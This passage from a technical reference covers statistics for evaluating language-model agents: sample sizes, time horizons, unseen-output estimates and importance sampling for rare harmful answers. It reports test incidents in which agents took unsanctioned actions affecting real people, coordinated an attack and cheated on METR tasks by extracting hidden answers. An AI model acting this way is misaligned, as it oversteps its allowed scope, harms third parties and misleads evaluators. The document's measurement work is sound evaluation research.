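$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 runs of the full test to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

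The spread between runs doesn't include question noise, the variation due to which problems are in the test, so this calculation applies only to the 500 problems tested. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.5 points as a score on those problems, and about 1.6 points as an estimate for new problems of the same kind.

### What counts as one observation

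A long agent run can contain the same kind of failure several times, so an evaluator has to decide what to count. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced this choice after a test of hacking ability in July 2026. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs.

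The 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs average 0.16 per run, a reasonable figure for estimating how much there will be to clean up. This average is not the probability that a run goes wrong, because an agent that has taken one such action is much more likely to take another. AISI says the 19 cases clustered into a few connected behaviours rather than being separate incidents. To estimate how often a run includes any unsanctioned action, the evaluator has to count the runs with at least one. There were ten, or 8.2% of the 122, with an exact 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6% by the method described earlier.

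Even this figure doesn't describe any single model's policy, because it combines runs from seven models. Seventeen of the actions came from nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
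| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The combined rate of 8.2% depends on how often AISI ran each model, and would have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5. The set-up also varied, because the test compared two simulated networks and a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

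The intervals also assume that runs are independent, but AISI found that some weren't. Later agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online. The earlier run may have made trouble more likely in later ones, so the real uncertainty about the rate is larger than the intervals indicate. After each run, the evaluator would have to reset everything the agents can reach, including anything they left on the internet, to get a sound estimate.

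Agents that run at the same time can influence each other even more directly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that some 1,200 OpenAI agents had been communicating with each other and that about 700 of them joined a single attack. Their decisions were therefore not 1,200 independent draws.

The correction factor for pooled answers in the previous section, 1 + (*K* − 1)ρ, shows how much such contact can matter. If 1,200 agents share an environment and the correlation between any two of their outcomes is only 0.1, the factor is about 121, and the 1,200 outcomes carry as much information about the underlying rate as about 10 independent ones. With strong coordination, it is better to treat the whole group as one run. An evaluator who wants to know how often groups of agents behave this way then needs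 many groups, each started separately.

The rate of a behavior per run also depends on how long the runs last. An agent that works for ten hours has more opportunities to delete a file than one that works for ten minutes, so a rate per run means little unless the evaluator also states how long the runs were or what stopped them.

### The 50% time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, summarises an agent's success on tasks of different lengths in a single number, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, which is usually several times less than people take on the tasks it completes.

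According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation gives an agent over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each task six times. It then fits a logistic curve to the results. With *t* for the time a person needs, *H* for the horizon and β for the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

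The agent's predicted success rate is one half when the task length *t* equals the horizon *H*. With a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1, for example, the predicted rate is 80% on 2-hour tasks and 98% on tasks of about 10 minutes.

An agent's time horizon depends on its success rates over the whole set of tasks, so completing one 8-hour task shows that the agent can do that task but doesn't establish its horizon. The horizon is a property of the policy and not of the weights alone, because it also depends on the scaffold, which METR chooses by trying the model on a small separate set of tasks, and on METR's token and time limits.

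A success rate of 50% near the horizon can again mean two things, and METR reports where one model fell. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was about 50%, five attempts would solve at least once about 66% of all the tasks in this range, compared with 97% if every task were a coin toss. It would solve about 34% of them five times out of five, compared with 3%. (Six successes out of six are compatible with a true rate as low as 54%, so some of the "always" tasks may be less certain than they look.)

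In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warns against concluding that people can hand over to an agent any task shorter than its horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths. That is close to the 299 clean runs needed to exclude a failure rate of 1%. The estimate would also require well under 1% of those tasks to be faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

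The 50% horizon is imprecise too. In the same note, METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The task set contained few long tasks, and rerunning the same tasks would do little to narrow the interval.

In June 2026, the choice of grader mattered even more than the choice of tasks. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs.

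| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change an agent's success rate. Suppose that in six runs of a long task, the agent cheats in three, solves the task properly in two and fails in one. Its success rate is 2/6 if cheating counts as failure, 2/3 if the evaluator leaves those runs out and 5/6 if cheating counts as success. If it cheats in all six runs, the three methods give 0%, no result and 100%. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks when it left out the runs with cheating, which helps explain the very wide interval in the middle row.

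Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent completes tasks in a permitted way, which is what an employer would usually want to know. Counting it as success measures how often the agent gets past the automatic scoring. Leaving out the runs with cheating is meant to estimate how the agent would do if it never cheated, but this works only if those runs would otherwise have gone like the others. If the agent tends to cheat when it is stuck, the estimate would be too high.

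METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate, like the horizon, is a property of the whole policy.

The two larger figures were also far outside the range the tasks could measure, since METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with this set. METR published a more recent update in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

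## Outputs not yet seen, and telling two distributions apart

The estimates so far start from a behaviour someone has already named, such as an unchecked refund or a deleted file. An evaluator may also have questions about the whole distribution of outputs, including how often a model does something nobody has seen it do yet, how varied its outputs are, and whether an update has changed its behaviour at all.

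### Grouping outputs into categories

A language model can produce far too many strings for any feasible sample to show how probability is spread over them. Suppose the chance that two runs match word for word is one in a billion. A sample of 1,000 runs contains 499,500 pairs, so the chance of even one exact match is about 1 in 2,000. The evaluator almost always gets 1,000 different strings, each with an observed frequency of 0.1%. Their true probabilities are far lower and may differ from each other by factors of millions, but the sample does not show this.

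Evaluators therefore group outputs into categories, for example by final answer, position taken or an agent's strategy, and estimate how often each category occurs. The grouping works like a grader with more than two verdicts, and the earlier formulas apply to each category separately. The right grouping depends on the question. A bank worried about leaks can put every polite refusal in one category, while a company that cares about tone would need to divide them into several.

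### The chance that the next run is new

Suppose a company runs its support agent 200 times on the same complaint about a lost parcel and groups the runs by what the agent does. Twelve kinds of response appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run produces a new kind of response is 12/200, or 6%. In general, the estimate is *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*, where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* runs.

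To see why this works, pick any of the 200 runs and imagine that it had come last. It would have been new at that point only if no other run fell in its category, and this is true of 12 runs out of 200. More formally, a category with probability *p<sub>j</sub>* appears exactly once in *n* runs with probability *n p<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Adding this up over all categories and dividing by *n* gives

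$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n} = \sum_j p_j\,(1-p_j)^{n-1}$$

Each term on the right is the probability that the first *n* − 1 runs miss category *j* and the next run hits it. The estimate therefore equals, on average, the chance that the next run after *n* − 1 runs produces a new category. *Forking* (2026) also uses this identity. As an estimate for the run after all *n*, it is too high by at most 1/*n* on average.

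The idea came from ecology and code breaking. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used the rare species in a sample of animals to learn about the species they had missed. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) says that Good published the estimate in 1953, after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. It also says that the wider Good–Turing method, which also adjusts the probabilities of categories already seen, does worse than plain frequencies for common categories.

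If a model chooses among 100 equally likely categories, the categories that don't appear in 200 runs hold 13.4% of the probability on average, and the estimate of that share averages 13.5%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) simulated 100 categories with equal probabilities and with very unequal ones, and the estimate was close to the true value in both cases.

A single estimate can still be far from the true value. If *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number of categories seen exactly twice, a rough standard error is √(*f*<sub>1</sub> + 2*f*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*. With 12 categories seen once and 5 seen twice, this is 2.3 percentage points, so the true value behind the 6% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for every distribution, but its margin at 200 runs and 95% confidence is 36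 percentage points.

### What the estimate leaves out

The company knows that about 6% of runs will produce something new, but not what it will be. The agent might apologise in an unusual way, or it might send one customer's address to another. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* when they searched for short instructions that improve a prompt. They could estimate how many useful instructions their search had not yet found, but they warn that one could have an unpredictably large effect. Their attempt to model the largest effects directly failed.

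The method they used, which ecologists call capture–recapture, gives a lower bound on the number of unseen categories:

$$\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

For the parcel complaint, this is 12 × 11/(2 × 6), or 11 kinds of response. If at least 11 kinds share about 6% of the probability, they average roughly half a percent each or less, so another 200 runs would probably miss many of them too.

A low estimate doesn't show that the agent is safe. Suppose it gives one of three standard responses in 99.9% of runs and does something dangerous in the rest. About 82% of samples of 200 runs will contain only the standard responses, and the estimate will be 0%. By the rule of three, the rate of any particular behaviour that didn't appear could still be as high as 1.5%.

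The estimate also depends on how outputs are grouped. If the company treats every exact string as its own category, all 200 runs will probably be unique and the estimate will be 100%. That is correct, since the next string will almost certainly be new, but it is not useful. A grader that wrongly splits one kind of ordinary response into several also inflates the estimate. The estimate covers only what the same sampling process would eventually produce, as Spangher and colleagues stress about their own estimates.

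### Estimating how many theorems a model can name

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to language models' knowledge in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems at temperature 1. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematics sites, and counted two names as one theorem if both led to the same page. GPT-3.5 produced 868 theorems and GPT-4o produced 702, but the frequencies of GPT-4o's theorems suggested that more of them had yet to appear. The estimated totals reversed the models' order, with 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o.

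These totals require a forecast far beyond the next run. If an evaluator draws *t* times as many further samples, the classical estimate of the number of new categories is

$$t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

where *f<sub>s</sub>* is the number of categories seen exactly *s* times. With *t* = 100, the multipliers are 100, −10,000 and 1,000,000, so tiny accidents in the counts swamp the answer. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version that keeps only the first 6, 8 or 10 terms and greatly reduces their weights.

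To check the method, they hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the rest. But the published totals use *t* = 100, and some contradict each other. For Mistral 7B, the estimated total is 1,723 for diseases of particular body parts and 1,276 for diseases of all kinds, although the second group includes the first. The theorem estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have the same problem.

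Li and colleagues chose *t* = 100 because the estimates stopped growing at around *t* = 80. The smoothed formula forces them to level off, however. With eight terms, the weights approach 8, −28, 56 and so on as *t* grows, whatever the data, so the levelling off doesn't show that a model is running out of theorems. The paper's claim that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge is therefore much less secure than its short-range predictions. (The 20 theorems in a list are also not independent draws, because a model that has just named Pythagoras's theorem will usually move on to another.)

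### Diversity

Ten good answers can still make a poor set if they all contain the same idea. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that pressing a chatbot's regenerate button ten times tends to give ten differently worded answers clustered around one idea. The runs are independent, so an idea that has already appeared is just as likely to appear again. An idea with a probability of 60% will appear in about six of the ten answers.

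One measure of diversity is the chance that two runs fall in the same category. The share of matching pairs in the sample is an unbiased estimate of this chance, for the same reason that pairs of runs give an unbiased estimate of pass^2. Two other measures are the number of distinct categories in a sample of fixed size and the entropy that Graham and colleagues applied to incompatible positions.

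These measures can rank two models differently. Suppose that when asked for a story plot, model A uses one plot 90% of the time and each of 100 others 0.1% of the time, while model B uses 20 plots equally often. Two stories from model A share a plot 81% of the time, compared with 5% for model B, so model B is better for a reader who wants two stories with different plots. But 1,000 runs of model A contain about 64 different plots, compared with only 20 for model B, so model A is better for a publisher collecting as many plots as possible.

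Li and colleagues counted distinct answers in 1,000 runs of two open-ended prompts. They turned each answer into an embedding and treated answers as equivalent if their embeddings were close enough.

| Model | Uses for a language model | Dream jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 696 | 133 |
| Llama 3 3B | 428 | 770 |
| GPT-4o | 165 | 409 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 7 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than four times as many distinct answers as GPT-4o to one prompt and less than a third as many to the other, so which model is more diverse depends on the prompt. The counts also depend on how close two embeddings must be for two answers to count as the same, and on which embedding model the evaluator uses. In *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, a larger embedding model distinguished lines of mathematical reasoning that a smaller one did not.

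The paper's own method draws a pool of candidate answers and picks a subset of probable answers whose embeddings are far apart. On school maths problems, this made the sets more diverse, but the chance that a set contained a correct answer changed by at most about 0.01. The embeddings separated correct from incorrect reasoning only weakly, so spreading the answers out did little to help find a correct one.

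### Asking a model for random draws

Sometimes the user specifies the distribution, for example by asking for a random number or for survey answers that match a population. Any single reply can be acceptable even if the frequencies across replies are wrong, so checking those frequencies requires many replies.

Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, asked models for uniformly distributed numbers between 0 and 1. The 510 numbers they collected from ChatGPT-4 and the 200 from Codex were far from uniform. They then tested Llama models with 7 to 65 billion weights. In one test they used a fixed prompt and treated each number as a separate draw, and in the other they had the model write a list in which each number could depend on the ones before it. Separate draws generally came closer to uniform. The largest models did well when the prompt also contained many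 example numbers.

In a harder task, the models had to produce simple sentences, such as "the cat liked the dog", from a grammar that gave each word a set probability. All the models struggled to do better than distributions chosen at random. Alpaca, a version of the smallest Llama model trained to follow instructions, had larger errors than the original. These models are long out of date, so current ones may have very different errors.

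An evaluator who repeats such a test has to allow for sampling noise. Suppose a model picks a digit from 0 to 9 in each of 200 runs. A common measure of error, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and requested shares. Even a perfect random source would average a distance of about 0.08, because the ten digits would rarely appear exactly 20 times each. A result of 0.10 is therefore unremarkable, while 0.30 is strong evidence of a fault.

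### Telling two close rates apart

Sampling noise also makes two sets of outputs from the same policy look different. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an update has changed the rate of one behaviour. For rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> that differ by Δ, the formula used earlier to compare two agents, again with an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, gives roughly

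$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\big(p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big)}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each version.

| Rate before | Rate after | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference, Δ. But if the old version never shows the behaviour, a few occurrences are enough to reveal the change, and the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ<sup>2</sup>.

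Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the rates are equal. If 20 out of 200 runs show the behaviour both before and after the update, the 95% interval for the change is about 6 points either way, so the rate could have risen from 10% to nearly 16%.

### Comparing whole distributions

An update can also change behaviour that the evaluator isn't counting. A two-sample test looks for any difference between two sets of outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops one for people who use a model through a company's API, the interface through which software sends prompts and receives answers. These users see only the answers, not whether the company has quantized the weights (stored them with fewer digits) to save money or added a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies the text later.

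Comparing exact strings would be useless, because the two samples would rarely have any in common. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Let *k̄<sub>PP</sub>* be the average count for pairs within the reference sample, *k̄<sub>QQ</sub>* the average within the API's sample, and *k̄<sub>PQ</sub>* the average for pairs with one answer from each. The test statistic, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

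$$\bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages have the same expected value, and the result should be near zero. Averages of 12, 14 and 11 matching tokens would give 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. To check whether 4 is surprisingly large, the evaluator can pool the two samples, split the answers at random into two new groups and recalculate the result, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles give 4 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

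The power of such a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It had much less power against 16-bit weights, which are close to the 32-bit originals. It usually detected fine-tuning after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

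In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 API endpoints for less than a dollar each. Each endpoint was a particular Llama model served by a particular company. Eleven gave outputs that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights, whether the weights were run at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Some differed more than a different language model would have.

A significant result doesn't show that the service is worse. Differences in the test statistic explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test. An evaluator who cares only about accuracy can replace the token count with a measure of whether both answers are correct, but the statistical test will then miss other changes.

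### Honest differences between providers

Later researchers found weaknesses in this approach. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time. When a provider answered a random 20% of requests with a different model, the test did no better than chance. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, which could lead an evaluator to accuse an honest provider. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The evaluator ranks that answer among answers from a trusted copy of the model, and if the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

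Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, focus on false accusations. Providers may use different temperatures, truncation, repetition penalties or default system prompts. Each combination is a different policy by this reference's definition, but a customer may still have received the model they paid for.

Their method needs the weights of the advertised model. It measures how surprising each answer is under those weights:

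$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the negative logarithm of the probability of token *t*, and *H<sub>t</sub>* and σ<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup> are its expected value and variance under the model. Changes in settings tend to shift all the answers' scores together, so the method first finds the single temperature that brings the average score closest to zero. Answers from another model still stand out after this adjustment. The method then counts the scores above 3 and compares the count with those from local copies of the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

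With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Mei and colleagues also adapted Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test to allow for the same range of settings. On short answers, neither adapted test ever detected 10% substitution by the main substitute models.

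When the developer's own platform served the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, in place of Qwen3.8-27B and gave long answers, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. It flagged an endpoint that added its own system prompt far more often, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

### Choosing prompts that are sensitive to change

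Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues reduce the number of runs by looking for prompts on which two first tokens are tied for most likely (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). Suppose a small update raises the score of one of these tokens by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the change would take over 600,000 runs of each version. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, which a few runs can reveal. The 1/Δ<sup>2</sup> rule still applies, but the method makes Δ much larger for the same change in the weights.

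To find such prompts, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that give more than one answer. Ties are common, and the researchers attribute this to rounding and small numerical variation between runs. They then send five prompts three times each and compare the answers with 50 earlier answers per prompt.

Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In tests on deliberately altered models, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a temperature-zero version of an older test by Gao and colleagues at the same cost. The older test reached 88% at $67 a year.

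Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion weights. But the method can also detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may make no practical difference to users. After detecting a change, an evaluator still has to rerun the tests for the behaviours that matter, at the temperature people use.

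## Estimating behaviours too rare for plain sampling

Plain sampling means running the model as it is and counting how often a behaviour appears. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20% this way takes nearly a million runs. For a rate of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a 10% standard error would require about 10<sup>11</sup> runs. A model that handles billions of requests a day could still show such a behaviour daily.

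Two older statistical techniques, importance sampling and multilevel splitting, can need far fewer runs than plain sampling. Both make the behaviour common in the sample, then correct the estimate to account for this.

### Drawing from a second distribution

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws outputs from a second distribution, the proposal, in which the behaviour is common. Write *p*(*y*) for the probability of output *y* under the original model on a fixed prompt, *q*(*y*) for its probability under the proposal, and *h*(*y*) for the grade. The per-prompt rate is the sum of *h*(*y*)*p*(*y*) over all outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*y*) changes nothing:

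$$p = \sum_y h(y)\,p(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)$$

The right-hand side is the average, under the proposal, of the grade times the weight *w*(*y*) = *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*). So the evaluator can draw *n* outputs from the proposal and compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(Y_i)\,h(Y_i)$$

Each term has expectation *p*, so the estimate is unbiased. If the proposal produces an output 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a case. Anyone who can see the token probabilities of both the proposal and the original can easily compute the weights.

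Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and the proposal shows the behaviour in 10% of draws. In the ideal case, every output that shows the behaviour is exactly 1,000 times as probable under the proposal, so all these outputs have a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 draws contains about 50 cases, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.1}{500 \times 0.1}} \approx 13\%$$

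Plain sampling would need about 555,000 runs to be as precise.

### Missing outputs and huge weights

The proposal must be able to produce every output in which the original model shows the behaviour. Otherwise the estimate is too low on average, however many draws the evaluator takes. Using top-p truncation for the proposal but not for the original could exclude some of these outputs.

A proposal that produces some of these outputs only rarely is almost as bad. Suppose a model leaks a password either by quoting it or by spelling it out letter by letter, each with probability 1 in 20,000, so the total rate is again 1 in 10,000. The proposal quotes the password in 10% of draws but spells it out in only 1 in 100,000. A quoted password then has a weight of 0.0005, and a spelled-out one has a weight of 5.

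In 99.5% of samples of 500 draws, the spelled-out version never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 13%. In the other 0.5%, a single spelled-out password adds 5/500, or 1%, to the estimate, making it about a hundred times too high. Averaged over all samples, the estimate exactly equals the true rate.

Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error into two parts. If *r* is the behaviour's rate under the proposal, then

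$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat{p})}{p^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right)$$

where *D* is the variance of the weights among draws that show the behaviour, divided by the square of their average. The ideal case has a *D* of zero. In the password example *D* is about 2,500, and 500 draws have a relative standard error of about 700%. Plain sampling would have done better, with about 450%.

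Weights are likely to be uneven for language models because an output's weight is a product over its tokens. If the original gives each token 1.05 times the probability that the proposal does, a 200-token answer has a weight of 1.05<sup>200</sup>, or about 17,000.

An evaluator can keep the weights small by taking each draw from the original model with probability one half and from the proposal otherwise. With this mixture as the new proposal, no weight can exceed 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of plain sampling. But 500 draws from the mixture would still almost never include the spelled-out password.

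The sample itself may not show that outputs are missing. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)<sup>2</sup>/Σ*w*<sup>2</sup>, which is low when a few weights dominate. In most samples from the password example, the 50 or so leaks have identical weights, so their effective sample size is as high as it can be. Yang and colleagues use it as rough feedback, but warn that it can't guarantee coverage of outputs nobody has drawn. Checking that the weights of all draws average about 1, as they should, wouldn't help either, because the missing outputs hold only 0.005% of the original's probability.

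Grader errors also distort the estimate more than in plain sampling. In the ideal case, an ordinary refusal would have a weight of about 1.1, compared with 0.001 for a real case. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal in 500 draws, the estimate rises by 0.2 percentage points, more than twenty times the true rate.

### Rare harmful answers to a fixed request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often models give harmful answers. They first used brute force, giving five open-weight models 313 harmful requests that contained no tricks to get round safety training. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring at least 0.75 as harmful.

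| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request affected which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples it gave harmful answers to more.

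The last column is a kind of pass@10,000 in which a harmful answer counts as success, so it doesn't show how common harmful answers were. A request that gets a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted. A request that never gets one has the same chance if the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge wrongly flagged its answers less often than this, at most about 1 in 50,000 if the errors were spread evenly over the requests. The error rate may have been higher on the other models' answers.

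As the proposal for importance sampling, Angell and colleagues used an altered copy of each model that was more likely to answer harmfully. They drew 1,000 answers per request from this copy, and most of the resulting estimates agreed closely with those from the 10,000 plain samples. They report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 draws were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

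In the ideal case, with the same rate and number of draws, the gain was over 1,000. The reference is too noisy at such low rates to show how much of that gain the method achieved. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a reference from 10,000 draws is zero 37% of the time. The researchers left out requests with a reference of zero, so the lowest remaining reference is 1 in 10,000. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 either drops out or gets a reference at least ten times too high. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 draws give an exact 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18% for the true rate.

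They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped more with flattery, the rarer behaviour.

Estimates that took less computation made it practical to study how wording affects the rate. Grok 3 rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each and declined to rewrite the other four. The rewrites were not meant to make the requests more effective, but they often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's rate was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful of the 25 alternatives.

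Plain sampling confirmed the high rates, but it can't confirm the very low ones. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate was 5 in a trillion, which may only mean that the altered copy seldom produced the kind of harmful answer the original would give. The main finding, that a rate measured with one wording is a poor guide to the rate with another, doesn't depend on these low estimates. If Phi-4's true rate on the original xenophobia request were as high as 1 in 10,000, the rewording would still have raised it nearly 2,000-fold.

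The experiments covered single answers from models without a separate reasoning stage. For a reasoning model, the weight must include the probability of the hidden reasoning as well as the answer. For an agent, the evaluator doesn't need to know the environment's probabilities, which cancel because a website responds to a given action in the same way whichever model took it. But the evaluator must still multiply the ratio of the two models' probabilities over every token in the run, so the weights are likely to be very uneven.

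### Events with rates that can be computed separately

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of noisy references by choosing artificial events. In their main test, the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in an output of up to 50 tokens. To find its true rate, they let the original model write freely and, at each position, recorded the probability it gave to the target token *v*. For one run *y* of length *L*, they calculated

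$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\ \times\ \mathbf{1}[v \text{ has not appeared yet}]$$

The token can make its first appearance at only one position, so the probabilities of a first appearance at each position add up to the rate. Averaged over runs, this sum is exactly the rate. If the token has a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> at each of ten positions, a run gives 10<sup>−9</sup>, whereas counting appearances would give zero in nearly every run. For the rarest events, the references had standard errors of only about 1%.

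The researchers tested their own method, which also draws from an altered copy, on more than 300 events with GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion weights. For single-token events with rates between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−7</sup>, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute used to make the copy. With 128 draws from the GPT-2 copy, 95% of the estimates for a typical event rarer than 10<sup>−7</sup> were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, which is crude but enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

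They measure error in orders of magnitude because squared relative error can mislead. An estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801 to the squared error, while an underestimate adds at most 1. A method that occasionally produces a huge overestimate will therefore look excellent in a test that happens not to include one.

The results show that importance sampling can work at rates of one in a billion, at least for small models and short outputs. They don't show that it will work for behaviours like giving harmful advice or deleting files, where nobody can calculate the true rate in this way.

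### Rare inputs

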